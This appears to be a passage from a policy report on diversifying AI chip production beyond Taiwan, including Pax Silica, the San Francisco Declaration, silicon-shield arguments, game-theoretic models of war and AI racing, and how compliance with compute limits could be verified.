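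South Korea starts from a stronger position. Samsung already makes 2- and 3-nanometer processors, although it has struggled to match TSMC's yields, the share of working chips on each wafer. SK Hynix has expanded production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Cheongju and expects to open the first fab of a large new complex at Yongin in 2027. More memory would relieve a shortage that limits AI companies today. But most HBM already comes from outside Taiwan, so if packaging stays scarce, extra Korean memory would not increase the supply of AI chips that would remain after a loss of Taiwan's production.

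India is at an earlier stage. Its government set aside about $10 billion for the chip industry in 2021. The Indian company Tata is building an $11 billion fab in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip, designed to produce 50,000 wafers a month using 28-nanometer and older processes. Micron has built a plant in the same state to package and test memory chips. These projects can train workers and supply ordinary electronics, but they add little to the production of AI processors in the near term.

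### China's separate chain

China is trying to build nearly every step of chip production at home because American export controls have cut it off from the best foreign chips and machines. In 2024 the government set up the third round of its national chip fund with about $47 billion. SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes some layers several times. It has made 7-nanometer chips this way and later moved to a more advanced process, but the additional steps raise costs and leave more room for defects.

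The scarcest step in production also limits China. SMIC could make more processors and still run short of domestic HBM. Chinese companies were only beginning to develop this memory when SK Hynix was already selling several generations of it. In June 2025, an American official estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made working chips.

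Chinese companies can build useful systems without matching every foreign component. They join many weaker chips together, which uses more electricity but reduces their dependence on any one supplier. Elcano expects China to dominate some important parts of the chip industry within a few years. China already leads in refining several minerals that the American-led supply chain still depends on, so the Chinese and American-led chains are less separate than either government would like.

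### What spreading production costs

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that the company's chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than similar ones from Taiwan. That increase is easier to absorb in an AI server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars than in a cheap device. TSMC told investors the same year that its overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later.

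Part of the higher cost comes from losing the scale of Taiwan's chip industry. Stimson counts more than 300 chip companies in Taiwan, and a fab there can get a repair crew or a missing chemical within hours. Chipmakers building elsewhere have to import many of these services or persuade suppliers to move too. This is partly why the Taiwanese government plans to raise billions of dollars for industrial parks in the United States.

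Spare capacity is costly as well. If a fab has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and makes 400,000 wafers, each wafer must cover $10,000 of those costs. If the fab keeps a fifth of its capacity free for emergencies, it makes 320,000 wafers, and each must cover $12,500. No company will pay for this voluntarily while customers want everything it can make. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers at the December ceremony, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." New fabs are adding to total supply for now, but buyers will probably use all of it, so fabs outside Taiwan would have no spare capacity if Taiwan's output stopped.

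Skilled workers are also scarce. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough people to install the equipment, and it brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. Cheng said Taipei was still asking Washington for special visa arrangements. A plant that relies on visiting Taiwanese engineers for its hardest problems might run for a while without them, but it would have trouble introducing the next manufacturing process.

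Fabs also need a lot of electricity and water. One EUV machine draws about a megawatt, and TSMC uses roughly 9% of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so moving some production abroad would ease pressure on its energy supply. But in the United States, fabs must compete for power with the AI data centers that use their chips.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to organize friendly governments around the whole supply chain. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to pressure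 other countries.

Qatar joined Pax Silica on January 12, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The United Arab Emirates and India soon followed, and by April there were 14 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate 2026 document about wider access to AI, had 35 signatories, but signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

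The group's makeup has changed as it has grown. Elcano, writing before the EU joined, described it as a circle of countries with frontier skills or large amounts of capital, and said India was absent because it had neither an advanced chip industry nor any other critical step in the supply chain. Later members include El Salvador and Panama, which make no advanced chips. Panama matters for shipping, and The National reports that the United States planned a "Pax Pass" to speed trusted cargo through the country. A larger membership can bring in minerals, ports and money, but it also makes it harder to agree on a demanding commitment.

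Taiwan, the most important place in the supply chain, is not a signatory to Pax Silica. It attended the launch as a guest and on January 27, 2026 signed a separate joint statement with the United States endorsing the group's principles. Hou (2026), in *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*, quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, as calling this a "major milestone", but Helberg gave no date for full membership. Most members have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Beijing objects when others treat it as a state. The separate statement lets Taiwan cooperate without forcing every member to take a position on its statehood.

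### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten participants, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies," which the text, reprinted by Tulsa Today, defines as goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains. These technologies qualify if their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse could seriously threaten security. The signatories also want to protect "critical infrastructure," meaning the physical and digital systems behind those supply chains, such as ports, communications, power supplies and logistics platforms.

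The definitions are broad enough to cover a chip design, a tank of purified gas or the software that schedules a container ship. Their breadth suits a supply chain with more than 50 points where supply is concentrated, but a customs officer could not use the definitions to decide whether to stop a particular shipment. Outlook India, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection from Chinese influence. The declaration contains no such list and does not mention China.

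The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favor innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*. The Dutch signature would matter most because of ASML. In response to the declaration, a Chinese spokeswoman opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

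Neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration obliges participants to produce or share chips. Elcano calls Pax Silica's founding declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduced no new chip policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that it came with no licensing requirements. Participants in the San Francisco Declaration promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government free to decide what its policies are. The San Francisco Declaration sets no budget, deadline or penalty.

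Binding rules come from national laws and separate contracts. A company that accepts CHIPS Act money must meet the grant's terms. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that Taiwan is preparing to criminalize unauthorized shipments of AI hardware to China because of commitments in its trade agreement with Washington. These rules deal more with where factories go and who may buy chips than with who would receive them in an emergency.

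Elcano expects the United States to put Pax Silica members ahead of other customers in a disruption. But members have no written right to priority, and they would be competing with American companies for the same chips. The International Energy Agency, which Western governments founded after the 1973 oil embargo, is a stronger model. Its members that import oil must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and the agency can coordinate their release. Governments can't stockpile processors in the same way because they go out of date too quickly, but Pax Silica members could store gallium, germanium and specialized chemicals. They could also reserve packaging capacity and agree on how to divide it. Elcano suggests shared reserves and supply insurance, but warns that dependence on Chinese refining will last at least a decade.

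## Whether spreading chip production lowers the risk of war over Taiwan

Chip plants outside Taiwan would limit the damage if a war stopped production on the island. Analysts disagree about whether they would also make a war less likely. Supporters of diversification say it would leave Beijing with less to seize or destroy, and Washington with less reason to fight. Critics think Taiwan's chips help keep the peace, so the world should not rush to replace them. Both arguments depend on assumptions about what Chinese and American leaders would do, some much weaker than others.

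### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the idea of the silicon shield in a 2001 book of that name. Taiwanese companies supplied much of the world's computer hardware at the time, and Addison compared the island to Kuwait, whose oil had helped draw the United States into war with Iraq ten years earlier. The shield is supposed to deter China in two ways. China would damage its own economy by attacking, because it needs what Taiwan makes. The United States needs it too, so Beijing should expect American forces to defend the island.

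The economic damage would be large. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, cites a 2022 forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association that American output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, quotes an earlier industry study, which estimated that a one-year stoppage would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, about 12 times what Taiwan's foundries would lose. Replacing those foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The chip industry had a reason to produce high estimates, since it was asking Congress for subsidies, but both estimates also predate the boom in AI chips.

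McCallion, a fellow at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, doubts that losses like these would stop Beijing. If Chinese leaders care enough about chips to hold back, he argues, they will probably wait until China can make its own. If they are willing to fight the United States over Taiwan, losing chips will not deter them. This is a little too simple, because losing chips would add to the other losses of war and could sway a government that is nearly undecided. But McCallion's first point means the shield will weaken as China's chip industry improves, whatever TSMC builds in Arizona. He also suggests that faith in the shield has contributed to Taiwan's low defense spending, which would make the island easier to attack.

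### Factories an invader could not run

Some American officials have worried that China might invade Taiwan to capture its chip plants. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind if China absorbed the island. If he is right, spreading production over more countries removes a reason to invade.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that China could use the fabs it captured. A sudden shutdown damages a fab's machines, and repairs can take months or years. Many engineers would flee or refuse to work. The fabs would also need parts, chemicals and new machines from ASML and other foreign suppliers, whose governments would probably stop the shipments. McCallion therefore calls the fabs a "hollow prize". He adds that China has kept spending heavily on its own chip industry and recruiting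 Taiwanese engineers, which suggests that it does not plan to get its chips by conquest.

China has made progress since he wrote, but it still could not supply everything an advanced Taiwanese fab needs. It therefore already had little temptation to seize the plants, and diversification can't reduce that temptation by much. These difficulties would not hinder an attacker who only wanted to stop production.

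### The American reason to fight

Taiwan's government hopes the United States will protect the island because it depends on Taiwanese chips. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called the island an "indispensable" partner in a November article in *Foreign Affairs*. Asked about the article, the US State Department praised Taiwan's industry and welcomed TSMC's growing investment in Arizona, which will gradually reduce American dependence on the island.

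Critics of diversification fear that it would make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, and that Beijing would notice. The first fear is plausible, but chips are only one of several American interests at stake. In March 1996, after China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, although American companies did not rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips at the time. Washington was concerned about its credibility with allies such as Japan and about China's growing power in the Pacific. It would still have both concerns if all AI chips were made outside Taiwan.

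Other analysts see a weaker reason to fight as an advantage. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the shield could trap the United States. McCallion goes further and argues that chips do not justify a war even now, before diversification has succeeded. He cites a 2016 RAND estimate that a year of severe war would reduce American GDP by 5 to 10% and China's by 25 to 35%.

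The American figure does not show that war would cost more than the 11% loss the industry forecasts from a cutoff alone. However, the two studies measured different things, and GDP leaves out deaths and the danger of nuclear war. A better argument for McCallion's position is that if the United States fought to save its chip supply, the fighting would probably stop the plants anyway, since they cannot run without imported fuel and chemicals. Protecting the supply is therefore a reason to deter an attack, but a poor reason to join the war after an attack has begun.

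Taiwan has deliberately slowed the loss of its importance. Under its N-2 rule, TSMC's foreign plants must use technology at least two generations behind what the company uses at home. MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, an Indonesian version of a CNBC report, quotes Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He puts the gap at four to five years and expects Taiwan's "silicon shield" to hold until the end of the decade. TSMC has a commercial reason to follow the rule. Its finance chief says introducing a new process takes hundreds of engineers who travel between research teams and factories within Taiwan.

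### How the shield could become a target

American dependence on Taiwan's chips might bring American forces to the island's aid, but it could also give China a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that a war would have cut off both countries when Chinese companies could still buy the best chips, but would mainly cut off the United States now that export controls deny China most of them.

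This would lead to an attack only if Chinese leaders believed that advanced AI will decide the balance of power, that the United States is about to gain a lead they cannot reverse, that the loss of Taiwan's chips would remove that lead, and that the result would be worth a war.

The evidence for the first two beliefs is thin. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether Xi thinks AGI is near. China has put more effort into using AI in industry and robotics than into a race to AGI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS paper, notes that influential Chinese figures seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That skepticism lowers the risk for now. But if it proved wrong, Chinese leaders could realize late and suddenly how far behind they were, and have little time to consider anything but drastic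 action.

The third belief is partly right, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most powerful processors and American companies would soon run short of new ones in a war. But they would keep the chips they already had. Suppose American companies own 10 million AI chips and add 6 million a year, while Chinese companies own 2 million and add 1 million. After three years of peace, the Americans would have 28 million and the Chinese 5 million, a lead of 5.6 to 1. If a war cut American additions to 600,000 a year and left China's unchanged, the totals after three years would be 11.8 million and 5 million, still a lead of more than 2 to 1. Assuming that China's additions would stay the same is generous, because its chipmakers would lose access to foreign machines and materials.

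An attack on Taiwan would therefore slow American AI but not stop it. A delay could be enough for a government that expects to catch up in other ways, such as with better software, but it is a small gain from a war that could turn nuclear. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list other reasons for Xi to hold back, including a weak economy and doubts about the readiness of China's armed forces, which have had corruption scandals and have little combat experience. They expect politics to remain the most important factor in Beijing's decision, with AI as an added incentive.

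China might see a blockade or a cyberattack as less risky than an invasion. Taiwan's fabs would shut down if the island ran short of fuel, and a cyberattack that damaged their control systems could also stop production. China could also attack the data centers where American companies use the chips. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so armed forces already treat such buildings as targets.

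Moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States makes an open attack on it far more dangerous for the attacker. Missiles fired at a fab in Phoenix would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whereas Chinese leaders might hope that Washington would stay out if they struck a fab in Hsinchu, on an island that Beijing claims as its own. The move offers much less protection against hackers, who could reach Phoenix as easily as Hsinchu and might hope that nobody could prove who sent them.

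### Dependence and exclusion in numbers

The two-period example of preventive war can show how access to chips affects the decision to attack. Treating China as the declining state assumes that Beijing sees itself falling behind in AI. In the version that ended in war, China's chance of winning would fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Its expected payoff was 1.1 from attacking at once and at most 1.0 from peace.

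Now suppose China buys many of its chips from Taiwan and would lose them in a war. This raises its cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3, so an immediate attack is worth:

2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9

Peace is still worth up to 1.0, which is now more than war is worth, so a peaceful deal is possible again even though the commitment problem remains.

Export controls reverse this effect. If China cannot buy the chips, it cannot lose them by attacking. Its cost of war falls back to 0.1, and attacking is again worth 1.1. War and peace are equally good for China at a cost of 0.2, so in this example controls that removed more than half of the extra cost would restore its reason to attack.

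Spreading chip production among American allies changes China's chance of winning a war rather than its cost of fighting one. China's present chance of 0.6 might be partly due to the war also depriving the United States of chips. If new plants elsewhere reduced that chance to 0.5, an attack would be worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, and China would prefer peace even if it had no access to the chips. The plants provide this benefit only once they can replace what Taiwan makes, and China can watch them being built in the meantime.

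Real export controls also allow much of the trade, and Chinese factories still buy ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and appliances. China and the United States are the world's two largest chip markets, as McCallion points out, and both would suffer badly if supply stopped. What China would lose in a war therefore lies somewhere between the two cases, and nobody knows how close it is to the turning point.

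### What research on trade and war finds

Political scientists have long tested whether trade keeps countries at peace, and the results depend on what they measure. Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of countries had fewer military disputes when their trade was large compared with their economies. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. Countries that expect to fight often stop trading first, which can make trade look like a cause of peace when it is partly a result.

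*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) provides the closest evidence on diversification. Using data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, it found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded a lot with other countries. Its explanation is that a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. By this logic, a China that could buy the same chips from Japan or South Korea during a war would have less to lose by attacking Taiwan. However, the data cover total trade, and a chip that only one company can make may matter more than its price suggests.

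Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), a study of great-power conflicts since the 1790s, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Copeland argues that a country that depends on trade has a strong reason to keep the peace if its leaders expect the trade to continue, but has a reason to fight while it still can if they expect a rival to cut the trade off.

The best-known case is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's reserves would have lasted two years at most, and its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before the navy ran out of fuel. They attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

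The comparison with China is limited because China, unlike Japan with captured oil wells, could not expect to run captured fabs. China also needs the best AI chips less than a navy needs oil to sail, since it can use older chips, as Chinese companies do. But like Japan, China has little reason to count on future supplies, even when it can buy some chips today, because Washington keeps changing its chip rules. Copeland's theory implies that a sale Beijing expects to be the last does little to discourage an attack.

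### What Chinese sources indicate

Public Chinese sources give chips a small role in decisions about Taiwan. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows the government to use force if Taiwan separates from China, if major events occur that would lead to separation, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. The law does not mention trade or technology. When Washington and Taipei agreed in January 2026 to move more chip production to the United States, MEXC reported that China's foreign ministry objected to any agreement that countries with diplomatic ties to Beijing sign with Taiwan, an objection that is not specific to chips.

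The economist Chen Wenling's 2022 statement that China "must seize TSMC" comes closest to supporting the idea of chips as a prize. According to McCallion, though, she was saying what China should do if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She presented TSMC as a remedy for sanctions, not as a reason to start a war. McCallion also attributes to an internal Chinese report the estimate that such sanctions after an attack on Taiwan could remove $2.6 trillion from the world economy, which suggests that some Chinese officials have seriously studied the economic cost of war.

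Chinese technology executives have spoken more openly about the shortage of chips. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business said nobody would deny that China had limited computing power, and the chief executive of DeepSeek has called access to advanced chips the company's most significant challenge. These remarks support the claim that export controls hurt Chinese AI, but they do not show that the shortage has affected the officials who plan for war.

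Public silence is weak evidence, since a government considering a strike on chip plants would be unlikely to announce it. Even so, the Chinese record fits Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view that politics comes first better than it fits a plan to fight over AI. It also suggests that diversification cannot remove the main cause of a war over Taiwan, because Beijing claimed the island long before chips were made there.

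### Attacks to preserve a monopoly

The United States could also have a motive to attack, although most of this debate assumes that China would be the attacker. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make a preventive attack over AGI more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

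The first state to build AGI could plausibly be the one that attacks, partly because it has already seen what AGI can do, while a state without it has to act on a forecast. The leading state may also believe that its new systems would help it win. If an American company built AGI first and a Chinese company was six months behind, the US government might be tempted to strike Chinese data centers or chip plants. One proposal in the United States would already have the government consider such strikes if China made a surprise breakthrough.

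In that situation, Taiwan's exposed factories would restrain the United States, because China could destroy them in retaliation. In the example's numbers, dependence on Taiwan might raise the United States' cost of war to 0.3, and successful diversification could lower it to 0.1 again. Diversification would then make American AI safer from attack but also make it easier for an American president to start a war. Supporters of diversification seldom address this possibility. It is remote, since China's nuclear weapons would restrain the United States far more than the loss of some factories would, but the reasoning is the same as for a Chinese attack.

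The RAND result also depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes it in his newsletter as a finding that the race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) argues that when advisers tell officials how powerful AI may become, they help them prepare for accidents and misuse but could also persuade them that a rival's progress is intolerable. Taiwan presents the same problem. Speeches about how much American AI depends on the island's chips strengthen the case for new factories, but a hostile planner can also learn from them what to attack.

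### The interval before new plants work

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They warned that China might see the years until then as a shrinking opportunity. An attack today would cut off most of the supply of advanced AI chips, but the share would be smaller once new plants open elsewhere. If Beijing ever meant to cut off that supply, it would have a reason to act early.

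Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that several political events together could also make these years highly volatile. Xi has ordered the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though the order does not commit him to attack. The Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and it could be Xi's last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

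McCallion made a similar argument about weapons in 2022, writing that if the United States strengthens its forces around Taiwan, China may decide to attack before the reinforcements arrive. Both warnings rest on the logic of preventive attack, and both are stronger if China's opportunity would disappear suddenly. But chip production will shift slowly. Jacobs reports that the United States would still account for only about 10% of world chip output in 2030, even after the projects now under way. If an attack in 2027 would set American AI back by three years and an attack in 2028 by two and a half, waiting a year would reduce the setback by only six months, and few governments would rush into a war over that difference.

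Beijing must also consider how its own dependence on foreign chips will change. If Chinese chipmakers expect to replace most foreign chips by the early 2030s, Beijing can expect a war to hurt China less then than now. For example, delaying might reduce the value of an attack from 0.3 to 0.2 because the United States would have new fabs, but also reduce the harm from lost imports from 0.2 to 0.1 because China would have its own. The net gain from attacking would be 0.1 either way, so Beijing would have no reason to hurry. It has a reason to attack sooner only if American dependence on Taiwan is falling faster than China's dependence on foreign chips.

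The dangerous interval therefore seems a real but modest risk that governments can reduce. McCallion advises easing tension with Beijing while new capacity is being built, for instance by avoiding official visits to Taiwan and public changes in American commitments. Companies could build packaging plants early, since these add most to the capacity that would survive an attack. The N-2 rule has the opposite effect, because it keeps the newest technology in Taiwan for years longer. Taipei accepts this because it worries more about losing American protection than about becoming a target.

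Taiwanese companies have become more willing to move. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that Foxconn chairman Young Liu said at a trade show in September that companies should "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu of the packaging company ASE agreed that this was politically right and said he did not think they had a choice. Taiwan also has an economic reason to spread its risks. In Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026), Glenn Tiffert of Stanford University's Hoover Institution warns that the island could become too dependent on chips and says it should save resources for other industries.

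### Who may buy the chips

American officials usually describe diversification in terms of where factories are located. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told the same trade show that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). Who may buy the chips matters just as much for the risk of war. The table compares four simple arrangements.

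| Where advanced chips are made | Can China buy them in peacetime? | Chips China would lose by attacking Taiwan | Chips the United States would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Taiwan | Yes | Most of its advanced chips | Most of its advanced chips |
| Mostly Taiwan | No | Mainly ordinary chips | Most of its advanced chips |
| Several US allies and partners | No | Mainly ordinary chips | A smaller share |
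| Several US allies and partners | Yes | Most of its advanced chips, if every supplier stops selling | A smaller share |

The second arrangement gives China the most reason to attack, because an attack would hurt the United States far more than China. It is also the closest to the present situation, although China still gets some advanced chips through licensed sales and smuggling. The third, which the United States is working toward, would remove much of what China could gain by attacking but would not increase what it could lose. The fourth is the only one in which China would have both less to gain from an attack and more to lose than it does today.

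Under the fourth arrangement, the shield would no longer depend on Taiwan's geography. If American, Japanese and South Korean plants sold chips to China in peacetime, and their governments had agreed to stop all sales after an attack, China would lose its supply even if every fab in Taiwan survived. That answers the worry raised by Martin and colleagues' findings, since China could not turn to another seller. But it works only if Beijing believes the sellers would act together, at great cost to their own companies. Beijing has some reason to doubt this, because Western chips continued to reach Russian weapons makers through third countries after 2022.

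A more serious drawback of selling chips to China is that it would strengthen Chinese AI, including military AI. An official who thinks AI will decide the balance of power would be accepting a stronger rival later in exchange for a lower risk of war now. China's dependence on foreign chips might not last, either, since Beijing would probably keep building its own chip industry while it bought from abroad. Selling somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, could be a compromise. Chinese companies would have something valuable to lose, while American companies would keep the best chips.

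No one knows how much such sales would restrain Beijing. They would have to continue long enough for Beijing to rely on them, and American policy has not been steady enough for that. Taiwan's plan to criminalize unauthorized shipments of AI hardware to China is also a step toward the third arrangement. If both governments stay on this course, the new plants will gradually protect American AI from an attack on Taiwan, but Beijing's reasons to avoid an attack will have to come from the other harms war would bring.

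## What makes the major powers hold back from binding commitments

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, without putting it in writing, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had accepted a limit on its AI that the other could enforce or even check. Distrust is only part of the explanation, since Washington and Moscow distrusted each other deeply and still signed several arms treaties. To accept a binding limit, a government also has to expect to gain from restraint and believe it would notice cheating.

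### When restraint pays

Suppose each government can either restrain its most advanced AI work or race ahead with it. The table shows what one government gains from each choice.

| Choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with little danger of losing control of AI | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with serious danger of losing control | 2 | 1 |

If racing is fairly safe, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

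A serious danger of losing control lowers the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff falls from 4 to 2, the game becomes the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A government then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which exactly one of two countries builds AGI. Both countries are more likely to speed up if the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risks of rushing. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, and concludes that these could also create conditions for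 cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that Beijing values racing alone at 2 and Washington values it at 4. Washington will then race whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this and races too, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race even if only one government considers racing safe.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how likely a catastrophe must be to make racing alone a bad bet. It assigns zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, a gain of W to winning the race, and a loss of D to a catastrophe. Racing alone is then a bad bet if the chance of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

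The harm from losing the race affects how much trust a government needs, although it does not appear in this formula. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and has a 20% chance of happening, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing to its rival is worth −1, a government should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the rival will too. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be 62% sure. Officials who describe defeat as unbearable therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they also take the danger seriously.

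### Which game the two governments think they are in

American officials mostly talk as if racing benefits the United States. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

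Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see "no single race, but multiple races", in fields such as manufacturing and robotics. China's delegates at the 2024 Geneva talks also treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical danger.

If Chinese leaders believe this, they have little reason to value a limit on the largest models, which would protect them from a danger they consider remote, slow their economy and preserve an American lead. They might then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, in which case better information about American conduct would not change their minds. Jake Sullivan thinks they see proposed limits as a trap, and this belief would explain why. They can also ask why China should make sacrifices to stop a race that American companies started.

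Many Americans doubt that China's indifference to AGI is real. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said people in the American AI community wonder whether China's focus on applications hides a secret program. Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the outputs, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

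Washington also fears a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions. American officials now believe that China's terms of entry to the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration put American companies at a disadvantage. Each government therefore expects the other to use negotiations to gain ground, and if that expectation is wrong, only evidence of what the other is doing could correct it.

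### What a rival could check

Most verification proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer one of the most detailed drafts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict, since they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

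The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and watch how their owners use them. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second each, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 technical methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. The table includes several of them, along with the inspections and human sources that Scher and colleagues propose.

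| Method | What it can check | Readiness | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Easier for new chips than for those already sold | A country's computing power and the sites of its data centers |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Usable now, but misses privately owned data centers | Customers and the scale of their projects |
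| Power and heat monitoring | Whether a large data center exists and is busy | Usable now for rough detection | Location and level of activity |
| Data center inspections | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Possible now if the host agrees | Equipment, security and perhaps the models |
| Meters inside chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype | Possibly only a total, depending on the design |
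| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now, but dangerous for some staff | Whatever the person knows |

Verification methods that work with cooperative parties may fail against a party determined to cheat. In tests with cooperative cloud providers, software recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against engineers who disguise their work. A power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

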